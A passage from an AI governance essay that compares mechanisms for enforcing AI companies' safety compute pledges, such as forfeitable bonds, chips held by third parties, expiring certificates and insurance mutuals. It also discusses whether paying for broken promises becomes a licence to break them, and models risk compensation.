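| Forfeitable cash bond | A trustee | A finding that the company broke its promise | Nothing directly, but the money can fund research or defences | The company gains more than it forfeits |
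| Expiring certificate | An independent certifier issues it | A date passes without a new check | Nothing, but the public claim ends | Customers and governments ignore the expiry |
| Silence counts as a lapse | A regulator or trustee applies the rule | A required report does not arrive | Nothing directly, but it activates another remedy | The company sends a false or empty report on time |
| Pool shared among companies | A body owned by its members | One member's audited shortfall | Compute supplied by the others | Several members lapse at once |

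**Compute held by a third party.** *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The country could place AI chips in another country that it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money in escrow, the chips could stay there indefinitely, because their owner would still benefit from them.

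A cloud provider could take the host's role for a company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how providers could verify what customers do and restrict their access to compute after a violation. In this adaptation, the provider would redirect the reserved chips to safety researchers. It would need to be independent of the company, because a provider that had invested in the company or relied on it for much of its revenue would hesitate to act.

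Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow. If the assets are returned on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then and break the promise afterwards. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. And a country with powerful AI might take the assets back by force. A company would be more likely to sue to recover them.

Under a simpler proposal from the AI Futures Project, companies could meet part of their safety requirement by donating compute to outside non-profits. If a company transfers the compute at the start of each quarter, the trustee has no shortfall to make up. This works only for research that outsiders can do.

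*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a cash bond for organisations that deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If evidence confirms that an agent has caused harm, the deployer forfeits the bond to people who had objected to the deployment and suffered harm. A bond for a safety pledge would instead need to be triggered by a breach of the pledge.

Catastrophe bonds are a different instrument despite the similar name. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes bonds in which investors put up the money and the AI company pays them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose their money, which pays for the damage. The company has an incentive to be safe because its fee rises if independent assessors judge it to be less safe. A company that broke a promise without causing a disaster would forfeit nothing.

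The amounts also look small. AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers, each paying about $10 million a year, could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Anthropic alone spent $500 million on compute and infrastructure about every eight days in the second quarter of 2026. Patell and Guest warn that a deposit that seems large today could become trivial if powerful AI makes its owner much richer, and they suggest increasing the deposit over time.

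A large enough bond could change what companies do, even though it restores nothing. In the earlier example, each of two competing companies gained by continuing, whether or not its rival paused. Suppose each promises to pause and posts a bond of 6. A company that breaks its promise pays its bond to the rival if the rival kept its promise, and to an outside fund if both broke theirs. The published designs do not include the payment to the rival, which is added here. The table shows the result for one company.

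| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | −9 + 6 = −3 |
| Company continues | 9 − 6 = 3 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

The company now does better by pausing in both cases. On these numbers, the bond has to be more than 5 if outsiders detect every breach, and more than 12.5 if they detect only 40 percent. The bond also helps with correlated lapses, because a company receives money if it keeps pausing after its rival stops.

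**An expiring certificate.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could commit AI chips to a set of rules for a fixed term, during which even the chips' owner could not cancel. The owner could agree to renew well before each term ended, so a missed renewal would warn others that the commitment was about to end. The devices could prevent some lapses outright if engineers could make them secure.

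A certificate could apply the same timetable without special hardware and, like the EU's farm units, would cover only what an auditor had recently checked. The auditor might confirm every six months that a company had met its compute pledge, with renewal due two months before expiry. Without a new audit, the company could no longer claim to be keeping its pledge.

The company also needs a reason to care whether its certificate expires. Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify participating AI developers, who would volunteer for the scheme and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the protection ended with the certificate, the company could then face expensive lawsuits. But broad protection might leave people harmed by a certified model with no one to sue.

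Certifiers would need agreed methods and enough trained staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposals for regulating advanced AI and finds that they specify measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions in much less detail than other parts of the plan. Without enough staff, a certificate could expire because no auditor was available, and its expiry would then reveal little about the company.

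**Silence would count as a lapse.** This rule adapts PACM's deemed reversal, and no known published AI proposal uses it in this form. A company would have to report every quarter how much compute it had delivered. If a report were more than 30 days late, the trustee would presume that the company had delivered nothing and would release the reserve or collect the bond. As with forests, the penalty for not reporting has to be larger than the penalty for admitting a shortfall.

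The rule would suit limits on internal use, where outsiders have almost no other sign of a lapse. It would not detect false reports, so auditors would need to check some reports at random. A deadline can also give a company a reason to withhold information from its evaluator, if the company may release a model whenever the evaluator is late.

Trout proposes that a few major AI developers pool their catastrophic risks in a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Government rules would prevent a developer from meeting the insurance requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. In a mutual, one member's carelessness would cost the others money, so they would have a reason to demand inspections. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests a mutual for frontier developers, with government support for losses too large for insurers.

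The precedent is insurance for nuclear accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for clear liability and compulsory insurance on this model, but not as a full substitute for regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 spread the cost of a reactor accident among insurers, backed by the federal government. It also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

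These pools would compensate people for harm, but a company could break its compute pledge for years without causing an accident, or cause one while keeping every promise. A pool that supplied missing safety compute would be new. Its members would be competitors, who might not want to share details of their research even if they were willing to inspect each other.

Of the five designs, the bond and the silence rule fit together best. A company could forfeit part of its bond if it reports a shortfall and all of it if it sends no report. Donating compute in advance is even better where outside researchers can use it, because the company then has less of its commitment left to break.

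### Whether a price becomes a licence

Critics have long objected that offsets let people pay to keep doing harm. People who work on AI safety have debated online whether employees of AI companies could offset their work on more powerful models by donating to safety research.

Some critics replied that certain harms cannot be offset. The law does not allow a murderer to compensate by saving someone else's life, and no donation could make up for creating a system that destroys humanity. Others pointed out that a promise to fund "safety" hardly limits how the money is spent, since it could go to research that also makes models more powerful.

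A less obvious criticism was that a donor's job and donation may depend on the same belief. Suppose an employee thinks a leading company can make powerful AI safe, and donates to researchers who share that view. If the view is wrong, both the job and the donation do harm or are wasted. The offset then fails when people need it, like a pool that insures a forest with trees in the next valley, which the same fire could burn. A better offset, such as funding the company's critics or building defences against its models, would still work if the company's approach to safety failed.

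The argument for putting a price on broken promises is that companies already break them, usually with little consequence. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received most of its promised compute, and nobody was entitled to collect the rest. A bond would have fixed the amount OpenAI owed for breaking the promise and given somebody a reason to claim it. It would also have shown in advance how seriously OpenAI took the pledge, since a company that expects to break a promise will not want to stake much money on it.

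The licensing objection matters less when the payment replaces what was lost. A forest owner who logs and then buys permanent storage for every tonne of carbon lost has paid for permission, but the climate is no worse off. The same is roughly true of a company that falls short on promised compute but delivers the rest promptly, in a form researchers can use. A fine, however, doesn't undo the release of a dangerous model. A company that breaks a promise not to release one should have to withdraw the model as well as pay the fine, and the payment should never count as permission.

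Even safety research that works can encourage a company to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster in a safer car. Suppose a company chooses a level of capability C after seeing how much safety work S has been done. The chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−C/S), and the company values the outcome at 1 + C if there is no disaster and 0 otherwise. If S is at least 1, the company's best choice is C = S − 1.

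| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Chance of avoiding disaster | The same chance if capability stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

In this model, more safety work makes disaster more likely, because the company uses it to justify building something more powerful. With a limit on capability, the same work makes disaster much less likely. The first result depends on assuming that extra capability always remains valuable. Airlines gain very little from flying recklessly, so better safety technology did make flying safer. If AI companies see much larger gains from extra capability, a compute pledge also needs a limit on deployment, and no reserve of compute can replace that limit if it fails.
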